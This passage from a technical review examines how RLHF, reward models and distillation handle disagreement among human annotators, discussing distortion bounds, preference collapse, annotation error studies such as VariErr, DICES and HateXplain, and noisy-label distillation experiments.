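The proof relies on a small minority with intense preferences. For $k=5$, suppose 11% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 89% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.05. The minority votes for the special response almost every time, and the majority votes against it only 56% of the time, so every pair splits 50–50. The votes therefore don't distinguish the special response from the others, although its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other. A teacher that reproduced the splits perfectly would not distinguish it either.

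Standard RLHF, which trains a policy against a pooled reward model, has a weaker guarantee. When the policy can put all its probability on the top-scoring response, the distortion can be as high as about $k$ for large $k$, and is never more than $D(k)^2$, or 6.4 at $k=5$. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the optimal $D(k)$. It drops the scalar score and looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Yet in the three-response example it gives A every time, because A wins a majority against both of the others, so a good guarantee on average satisfaction doesn't ensure that the minority ever gets the response it prefers.

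The paper's most alarming result is that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $k$ when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. The construction needs comparison data dominated by a response that the reference model almost never writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference model itself. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond with a finer analysis of RLHF in which the developer caps the rewards, focusing on the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model's output. In their subtitle, they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential case is therefore best read as a warning about comparison data that poorly matches what the reference model writes.

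$D(k)$ gets worse as people become more consistent. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, and this wavering is the only sign in the votes that the preference is weak. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that perfectly consistent comparisons contain no information about intensity. A teacher that replaced each vote with the voter's most likely choice would delete this information while appearing to remove noise. The paper also shows that a system that knows which groups its users belong to can match the optimal bound for every group at once. If group membership is unrelated to what people like, the system can't beat that bound in the worst case.

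### Turning scores into answers

A reward score keeps some trace of dissent until it is used to pick a single response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair of responses on which people split 51 to 49. An accurate reward model scores the first response only 0.04 higher, but a policy that only maximises the score will produce that response every time. The proof is almost trivial, and assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities and that training reaches the exact maximum. In the three-response example, such a policy always gives A, which 30% of people rank last.

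The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model stops the policy from always choosing the top response, but it also carries over the reference model's biases. With the penalty's strength $\beta$ set to 1, training on a reward model that has learned a 70–30 split in favor of A multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by 7/3. Distilling that reward model by Fisch and colleagues' method has the same effect. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the policy matches the 70–30 split. If it writes B nine times as often as A, the policy writes A only 21% of the time. If it writes A 99 times as often as B, A's share rises to 99.6%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme cases "preference collapse" and stress that they occur even when the reward model is perfect. A lopsided reference model can suppress the majority's choice as easily as the minority's, though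 Xiao and colleagues present collapse mainly as a threat to minorities.

The researchers then looked at two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they sampled two responses to the same prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since every extra word makes a response less probable. The finding is therefore hard to interpret as a loss of opinions, because a view that can be worded in many ways may be common in a model's output even if each wording is rare.

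Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety, which makes the policy's probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$. Without restrictions, it ruined OPT-1.3B's output, so they limited it to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. The limited version reduced the gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. These figures measure agreement with the reward model, which may misrepresent people's preferences. In the three-response example, a policy that matched the scores perfectly would give A 53% of the time, B 30% and C 17%. B would appear almost twice as often as C, although nobody ranks B first and 30% of people rank C first.

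### What is left for the student

A student trained only on a teacher's targets can't distinguish two populations if the teacher gives the same targets for both. The table compares the two opposed groups with the three other populations most easily confused with them.

| Information kept | Two opposed groups | Five groups | One wavering group | One firm group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each person's ranking | 70% A, B, C; 30% C, B, A | 40% A, B, C; 15% for each of four others | everyone leans A, B, C | everyone A, B, C |
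| votes for A over B, B over C, A over C | 70%, 70%, 70% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 64%, 64%, 76% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| reward scores for A, B, C | 0.58, 0, −0.58 | 0.58, 0, −0.58 | 0.58, 0, −0.58 | gaps grow without limit |
| winner of each pair | A, B, A | A, B, A | A, B, A | A, B, A |

A developer who has only the pooled votes can't distinguish the first two populations. A student trained on reward scores can't distinguish the first three, and to a student trained on hard targets, all four look unanimous. A larger student or more of the same targets wouldn't help. The student would also need to train on other data, such as the original votes or labels linked to the people who gave them.

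The student can also lose information that the teacher has kept. Some teachers read both responses together and output a probability for the pair, without scoring each response separately. Such a teacher could correctly output 0.7 for all three pairs. But a student that gives each response a single score can't reproduce those probabilities. If it trains on them with the usual loss, its scores end up at 0.58, 0 and −0.58 again, because a fixed target of 0.7 has the same expected loss as the votes behind it.

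### Using several reward functions

To get around the limits of a single scale, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted set of reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that rank A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. In the three-response example, giving a weight of 0.7 to a function that ranks A, B, C and 0.3 to one that ranks C, B, A would meet this condition exactly.

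The method requires data on how the votes split but not on who cast them, so it doesn't recover the real groups. A set of five functions that copied the five-group population would be just as well calibrated, and Halpern and colleagues state that they seek any set that fits the splits. They prove that finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, but that a small approximate set always exists. To reduce the average squared error to $\varepsilon$, the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, regardless of how many annotators there are.

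Another of their theorems allows a developer to discard outliers, meaning functions that disagree with the population much more often than the best available function does. This calls for some caution because it can remove a minority's judgments. In the example, the A, B, C function disagrees with a random voter 30% of the time and the C, B, A function 70% of the time. At the strictest threshold the theorem covers, with a perfectly calibrated set, a function is an outlier if it disagrees more than twice as often as the best one. A developer using that threshold would discard the C, B, A function and, with it, the judgments of the entire minority. The theorem gives no useful guarantee of accuracy at that threshold, so the problem is how a developer might use the theorem. However, a looser threshold would still remove smaller minorities.

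To build a set, the researchers train one reward model on the vote shares, then train each additional model on the remaining error, readjusting the weights each time. They tested this on four datasets, three labeled by human annotators and one labeled using other models' scores. On all four, two to four reward models were enough to match the splits on new prompts better than any single reward function that always picks a winner.

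That benchmark is weak because it treats a single reward function as if it predicted 100% for the winner of every pair. In the three-response example, this would give a squared error of 0.09 on each pair, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, read as probabilities of 64% and 76%, has an error of only 0.0036. Halpern and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a trained policy depends largely on how the reward function orders responses. That argument is reasonable if the developer then maximises the reward, but much less so for a student that learns from soft targets.

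Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a less expensive approach, in which one model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. They tested it on Anthropic's data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher in 25% of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Using the low end of each response's range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The range shows that people disagreed about a response, but it doesn't identify who objected.

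### When only one answer can win

A chatbot usually has to give one reply, so some rule has to settle the disagreement. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's 1950 theorem, which shows that no way of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to reward models, but concludes that every way of combining different preferences involves a value judgment. If so, the fact that some people lose out isn't a decisive objection to a pooled score.

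Following the majority is defensible, since always giving A gives 70% of people their favourite response. Drawing A or C at random in proportion to their support would treat the groups more evenly, but on average only 58% of people would get their favourite ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). Always giving B would avoid everyone's last choice, but nobody would get their favourite. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer may be better than any attempt to mirror the population.

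The stronger complaint is that developers often make this choice without stating it, or perhaps without noticing. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons produces a score that depends on how the developer sampled the pairs, modelled the labels and set up the loss, rather than recovering a neutral human preference. Developers who want majority rule can ask for it explicitly, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that a suitably reweighted Bradley–Terry loss makes the scores respect pairwise majorities. Without such a step, a developer who distils a pooled reward model could end up with red when most people wanted blue, because of how often green appeared in the data.

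## Annotation studies: how much disagreement is error

If a mistaken label is one that its annotator would retract, the simplest way to count mistakes is to ask the annotators again. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, a task in which an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Four annotators labelled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and marked whether each one made sense for its label.

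The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. The 221 they didn't uphold were spread over 188 of the 500 items, so an error rate of about 11% per label affected 38% of the items. Independent mistakes would affect roughly the same share, given almost four labels per item.

The items initially had an average of 1.76 different labels each. Removing labels that none of their original annotators upheld reduced the average to 1.50. If disagreement is measured as the number of labels beyond one per item, only about a third of it was error by the annotators' own account.

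The answer changes if colleagues judge the labels. When a label needed the approval of at least two of the other three annotators, the average fell to 1.28, which removes about 60% of the disagreement. For the "neutral" label alone, colleagues rejected 92 explanations that their authors still endorsed. A developer using peer review would count these as errors, although they are minority judgments. Colleagues also accepted some labels that the original annotator later rejected. One item paired the statement that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator who had called this a contradiction later rejected that label, while two of the other three accepted it.

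These proportions may not carry over to preference data. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a set that earlier annotators had disagreed on. Their own annotators, master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, were probably more careful than most paid crowdworkers. Some annotators may also have dropped a label because a colleague's explanation persuaded them, rather than because they noticed a slip.

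Chew and colleagues later applied their statistical framework to this dataset. The rate at which annotators rejected their own labels varied greatly from person to person but hardly at all from item to item. A difference of one standard deviation between annotators multiplied the odds of rejection by 3.3. They concluded that a separate truth for each annotator fits the task better than one shared truth. This variation is weak support for that conclusion, because one careless or unusually self-critical person among the four could produce it. Their better evidence is that certain pairs of annotators accepted each other's explanations more often than the annotators' general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues warn that even this could come from a shared shortcut or shared training instead of a shared outlook.

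Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the labels that annotators had rejected. GPT-4 did worse than people, and standard error-detection methods did much worse than GPT-4. A teacher reward model, which isn't designed for this task, is therefore unlikely to remove only the votes that annotators would retract.

### Repeating the same comparison

For chatbot responses, the nearest equivalent is to give annotators the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one response much better,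 and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

This is the strongest evidence that much disagreement is noise. By the earlier repeated-vote calculation, a match rate of 68% implies that one vote in five is a mistake. At that error rate, if seven of ten votes on a pair go to A, 83% of people would actually prefer A, and more than half of the votes for B would be mistakes.

The estimate is fragile, though. With 75 comparisons, the true match rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, which puts the slip rate between 12% and 31%. Annotators could also answer "about the same", so a change from a slight preference to a tie counted as a mismatch. Close calls would inflate the estimate too, although the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. In response to the result, they kept only the "much better" judgments for their reward model, 291 of the 673 in which participants had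 preferred one response.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that unstable answers are a general problem. They draw on a finding from the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers "non-attitudes", because the person answers without having an opinion. Other preferences are real but form on the spot, depending on what is on the person's mind. On this view, a minority vote may not represent anything that a reward model could preserve.

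Ghafouri and colleagues tested the idea on two public datasets of human feedback. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so averaging more votes wouldn't cancel it. But removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, and removing an inconsistent annotator discards that person's considered judgments along with the careless ones. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning.

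### Why annotators disagree about chatbot responses

Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs and looked for reasons why people might disagree. They counted a pair as divided if annotators chose opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. The researchers identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 divided pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to check whether they applied the categories consistently, and their agreement was moderate.

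| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | length | 38% | 44% |
| | format | 20% | 32% |
| | aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | safety | 16% | 0% |
| | limits on what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| | one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
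| | both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | false or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. In one example, people split between a 356-word and a 53-word answer on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

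The table doesn't quite establish this. "Errors" are faults in the chatbot's responses, which annotators may overlook or judge more or less severely. The category therefore combines label noise, such as overlooking a false statement, with legitimate judgments, such as forgiving one. No category exists for an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button, so the researchers could not have found such cases with this method. They also inferred the causes afterwards, without asking the annotators. Two responses usually differ in length even when annotators agree about them, so a difference in length is only weak evidence of why the votes split.

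Stronger support comes from pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. These made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. A careless click seems less likely to produce a strong preference than a slight one, but it can, since a quarter of the "much better" judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had changed three days later.

### Reward models on divided pairs

In principle, a reward model trained on every vote can learn a small margin for a divided pair and a large one for a unanimous pair. Zhang and colleagues checked whether this happens. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on either the majority labels or all the individual votes. They then tested the reward models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

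One of their measures is the chance that a model gives a smaller margin to a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and those trained on all the votes scored 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger public reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref, at 0.49 and 0.40.

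Training on all the votes lowered the average predicted probability of the preferred response from 79% to 67% on MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice. The model became less confident in general without learning which pairs were divisive. We would expect this if the model couldn't predict from the text where people would disagree, because the best it could then do is lower its confidence evenly across all pairs.

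Soft targets are not enough to preserve minority judgments in distillation, because they are only as informative as the teacher's margins. If a student were trained on the margins of these models, its targets would carry some uncertainty on each pair, but that uncertainty wouldn't show on which pairs a minority of annotators disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues got better results from reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response. One version, trained on all the votes and on how strong each preference was, scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted individual votes with almost the same accuracy as the model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref), so a developer comparing accuracy would not have noticed the difference. Another version, which predicted the distribution of annotators' ratings on a five-point scale, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2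 but was about two points less accurate.

The researchers also found that a language model used as a judge chose a winner about as often when annotators were divided as when they agreed. On MultiPref, it did so for 74% of divided pairs and 73% of agreed pairs. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the model chose the one that complied 68% of the time.

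### Two-to-one splits in hate speech labels

Many datasets have only three labels per item, which makes a lone dissenter hard to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts were "boundary cases", where every annotator chose either hateful or offensive. The researchers attribute this large share to people drawing the line between offence and hatred in different places.

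Disputes are only modestly concentrated at this boundary, which accounts for 42.6% of disputed posts. An even spread across the three possible pairs of conflicting labels would put about a third there. Posts with an offensive majority were the most disputed, at 67.9%, compared with 50.5% for hateful posts and 35.5% for normal ones. But random slips into a neighbouring category would also affect "offensive" most, because it lies between the other two.

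A more informative test uses the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. If people disagreed because one of them had misread the post, they should have highlighted different words. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words both annotators highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted. On boundary cases, the overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

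That is decent evidence against careless reading, at least at this boundary. But annotators could still have clicked the wrong label after reading or misunderstood what the labels mean. Most people would also highlight a slur whatever they concluded about the post. The researchers say that with three annotators, a two-to-one split could still come from one person misreading.

They then trained three classifiers from BERT, a small language model. One learned from majority labels and another from the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to make its prediction.

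| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Vote shares | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| accuracy, boundary cases | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| prediction matches a minority label, disputed posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| average confidence when wrong, boundary cases | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

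Muhumuza and colleagues read the drop of 22 to 28 points on disputed posts as a failure that no change in training could repair. But the score compares predictions with the majority label, and on these posts the majority label is itself partly luck. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a post offensive and 40% would call it hateful. If $p$ is the larger share, the chance that the two matching votes in a two-to-one split are for the more popular label is

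$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p)+3p(1-p)^2}=p.$$

Even a model that always predicted the more popular label would be marked wrong on 40% of such posts, so the classifiers' 55% to 58% may be close to the best possible score. Low accuracy on divided posts therefore doesn't show whether the model has lost a minority's view or just failed to predict who happened to label the post.

A fairer test would compare the model's probabilities with the share of votes, ideally with many more annotators per post. The confidence figures are a partial substitute. Training on vote shares made the model less certain when it was wrong, and keeping the annotators separate made it much less certain.

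### Unclear questions and consistent mistakes

Attentive people can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each would give the same answers if asked again, so a repeat test would make the disagreement look like a difference in values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement from unclear guidelines as noise, since better instructions would resolve it. That seems right if the developer had one meaning in mind. If not, writing clearer instructions also means choosing whose idea of helpfulness the labels will reflect.

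Error and real disagreement are hard to separate in safety ratings. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

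With 104 ratings per conversation, chance has little effect on the overall split, but the number of ratings can't explain why people disagreed. A safety expert's label, which five colleagues checked, differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In almost all of those, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. The crowd may have missed real dangers, or the experts may have applied company rules that ordinary people don't share.

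The way the researchers combined answers could also magnify small errors. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made the whole rating unsafe. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 1% of the time would mark 15% of safe conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences from rater error and poor task design needs more work.

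Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied that problem with the same data in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules, of the form "unsafe if the conversation contains X and Y", that best reproduced the rater's labels. They then compared each list with one fitted to the experts' labels.

Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. The task was to judge only the chatbot's response, so these raters had misunderstood it. Repeated votes would not expose this mistake. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disputes to guidelines that didn't specify whether such replies were acceptable. They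 add that ambiguity and values are often hard to separate, since clarifying a rule usually means taking a side.

The rules describe patterns in the labels, not the raters' actual reasoning. Still, the first pattern suggests that consistent dissent is not always a minority judgment. A teacher that overrode the labels of the raters who fit this pattern would remove noise, but overriding the labels of raters who objected to evasive replies might not.

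### What a majority vote leaves out

Oesterling and colleagues used the same method to look for views that a majority vote would drop. They fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group and compared these rules with ones fitted to the majority label across all raters. Most groups had distinct rules for conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on the overall majority labels would not learn these rules.

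Rater groups also differed from one another. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, college-educated raters objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, while raters with a high school education or less considered it safe.

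Disagreements with the majority were least visible in the rules of Generation Z, women, white raters and people with a college degree. These were the largest groups in their categories, so the overall majority reflected their views more closely. The rules that a majority vote would drop therefore came mostly from smaller groups. Size can't be the whole explanation, because women outnumbered men by only 62 to 61.

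Chance probably accounts for some of the pattern. If 40% of all raters would call a conversation unsafe, a random set of 16 raters, the number who were multiracial, would have an unsafe majority about 14% of the time. For a random set of 56, the number from Generation Z, the figure is about 5%. The smaller group would therefore seem to have more distinctive views even if the two groups thought alike. Oesterling and colleagues also report using all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed.

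Their method is also limited because its rules can label a conversation unsafe but never safe, so it would not detect a group that objected to excessive caution. The researchers suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group's rule flags it. This would protect people who see a danger that others miss, but overrule those who think a harmless conversation should be allowed. If a group misunderstood the task, its mistake could also become policy.

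Majority voting can also discard a response that most people like. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on contested local subjects such as religion, language and labour. Each prompt had three responses and three raters, who could accept as many responses as they wanted. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had the support of two or more raters. Choosing a single winner would discard the other widely supported responses, which the researchers call "hidden consensus".

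The 79% figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted responses. On the stricter count, all three people accepted at least two of the responses on 21.5% of prompts, which is also close to the figure of about 18% that random acceptance would produce. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they meant their answers. For example, one discarded response about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace won support for balancing moral principle against career obligations.

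Even if the pattern is real, losing an acceptable second choice is a different harm from losing a minority judgment, because someone who accepts both responses may be happy with the winner. The harm is greater when the responses reflect different histories. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. "1957" may be the more popular answer, but "1963" isn't a mistake, and a good response could explain both.

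The study is small, and its participants are not representative of the country's population. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model, so they could not observe whether the second response would disappear.

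## Experiments that replace noisy labels with a teacher's scores

Researchers can avoid distinguishing mistakes from minority judgments by introducing the mistakes themselves. They take a dataset with labels they trust, change some of the training labels at random, and check whether a model trained on the altered data still recovers the original answers. They know which labels are wrong because they changed them, whereas in experiments on human preferences nobody knows in advance which votes are mistakes.

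### Deliberately corrupted labels

In *Knowledge Distillation with Noisy Labels for Natural Language Understanding* (2021), Bhardwaj, Ghaddar and colleagues changed 25% or 50% of the training labels in seven tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. They trained a teacher, the 12-layer language model BERT-base, on the corrupted labels. They then trained a student, the six-layer DistilBERT, on a blend of those labels and the teacher's outputs. For comparison, they trained the same student model on the corrupted labels alone. They treated the benchmark's own labels on separate test items as correct.

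| Average score | Original labels | 25% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 83.2 | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| student, labels only | 78.5 | 71.6 | 54.7 |
| student, labels and teacher | 81.8 | 73.0 | 57.2 |
| gain from the teacher | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Distillation helped at both noise levels, but it helped most when the researchers hadn't changed any labels, so much of the gain probably doesn't come from removing the added errors. A small student often benefits from a larger teacher even when the labels are clean, as Hinton and his colleagues found with handwritten digits. When the student served as its own teacher, which removes the size advantage, the gain was 0.9 points at 25% noise and 1.4 points at 50%.

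The 50% column also appears to contain a copying error. On one task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, four of the five ways of training the student have exactly the same scores at 25% and 50% noise. Without this task, the gains are 3.5, 0.7 and 3.1 points, so the largest still comes from the original labels.

Results on individual tasks show more clearly what the student recovers. Flipping half the labels in a task with two options leaves almost nothing to learn. On one such task, judging whether a film review is positive, the student scored 55% from the labels alone and 60% with the teacher, not far above chance. In a task with three options, the correct label can remain the most common one even after half the labels have changed. On one such task, the student scored 72% from the labels alone and 75% with the teacher. These results fit Das and Sanghavi's theory, in which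 a student moves towards the most common label among similar items, whether or not the other labels are errors.

Bhardwaj and colleagues got their best results, 74.8 and 60.2, by training the teacher and student together while correcting suspicious labels. Early in training, models tend to fit correct labels more easily than wrong ones, so the researchers trained a classifier to flag labels that both models fitted badly, and the teacher then relabelled those items. They trained the classifier on items where they knew which labels they had changed. Nobody has a list of the wrong labels in human preference data, and the classifier could also flag considered minority votes, since those would be hard to fit too.

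### Distilling a reward model into a policy

Fisch and colleagues used distillation to fix a flaw in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the margin that the policy implies. With one label per pair, no finite margin minimises that loss. The researchers prove that if no response appears in more than one pair, and the policy can adjust each response's probability separately, the loss approaches its minimum as the probability of every rejected response goes to zero. The chosen responses only need some probability, however small, so the policy could put almost all of its probability on responses that nobody compared.

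Conflicting votes on a pair would prevent this by making the best margin finite. The flaw therefore comes from having too few votes per pair, and recorded dissent would help correct it.

The fix is the margin-matching loss from the first section, in which the policy's implied margin has to match that of a reward model trained on the same labels. The reward model's margin is always finite. An earlier remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), also sets a finite target but uses the same one for every labelled pair, whereas a reward model can set a margin of 0.3 for a close call and 3 for a clear one.

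A single reward model may still be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also developed a "pessimistic" version that uses several, $r_1,\dots,r_k$. The policy should maximise

$$\min_i \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i] \Big\} - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first part is the policy's average improvement over the reference model, according to whichever reward model shows the least improvement. The second part is the usual penalty for drifting, where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. To train the policy, the researchers minimise a related loss,

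$$\min_i \mathcal{L}(r_i,\pi) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r_i,\pi)$ is the margin-matching loss with $r_i$ as the teacher. The choice of reward models matters. A small set may not include a good one, while with a very large set almost any change looks bad to some reward model, so the policy hardly moves.

The training loss doesn't safeguard minority preferences, even though the objective plans for the worst case. Suppose one reward model scores A above C, another scores C above A by the same margin, and the reference model produces both equally often. Any shift towards either response scores worse under one of the reward models, so the pessimistic objective keeps the even split. But when $\gamma$ is small, the training loss is lowest if the policy matches one reward model almost exactly and disregards the other. The theorem that links the objective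 to the training method would cover this case only if the set of reward models also contained blends of the two. The researchers use the set to represent uncertainty about a single true reward and don't assign its members to different groups of people.

The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model, trained on human comparisons, relabelled every pair. After relabelling, the longer summary won 61% of the time. The experiment used seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, selected so that the longer summary won 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time. The students were policies built from PaLM 2-XS, a small language model. The raw-label baselines were DPO and IPO, trained on the oracle's labels for the same pairs. The oracle also evaluated the policies by scoring their summaries of new posts.

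The first distilled version used a single reward model as its teacher, the second added the extra penalty from the pessimistic loss, and the third used five reward models, each trained on a subset in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. All three beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won in at most half of the pairs, and the version with five teachers generally did best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, a single teacher without the penalty did best. DPO with the penalty but no teacher did no better than the distilled versions, which suggests that the teacher's margins mattered.

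The five teachers seem to have helped by offsetting the skew in the data. When shorter summaries won most of the training pairs, the policy often matched a reward model trained on a subset where longer summaries usually won. The oracle also tended to prefer longer summaries, so this moved the policy closer to the oracle's preferences.

The experiment is good evidence that distillation can cope with a skewed sample of comparisons. It doesn't test whether distillation removes wrong labels, because every label agreed with the oracle. This was true even in the sets where shorter summaries usually won, since the researchers varied only which pairs they selected. Nor does it test whether distillation erases minority judgments, because the labels didn't record human disagreement. If the oracle had learned to prefer A on a pair that split people seven to three, that pair would have entered the data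 as a win for A, exactly like a unanimous one.

Fisch and colleagues ran a second experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness data, apparently with the original human labels, and used the large language model Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. The gain almost disappeared. The policy trained with a single teacher won 48.2% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost the same share. The version with five teachers won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, a lead that would take roughly 5,000 comparisons to distinguish from chance.

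### Pairs that annotators were unsure about

If distillation works by cleaning up doubtful labels, it should help most on the pairs with the most doubtful labels. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*. They used two sets of about 10,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Annotators were confident in one set, where the two summaries differed a lot in wording, and less confident in the other, where the summaries were more alike. The students were policies built from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and the baselines were DPO and the five-teacher method of Fisch and colleagues. GPT-4o compared the policies' summaries of 1,000 news articles, with a human-written summary as a guide.

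| Win rate of the new method | Confident, different wording | Unsure, similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| against DPO | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| against five-teacher distillation | 80.9% | 79.0% |

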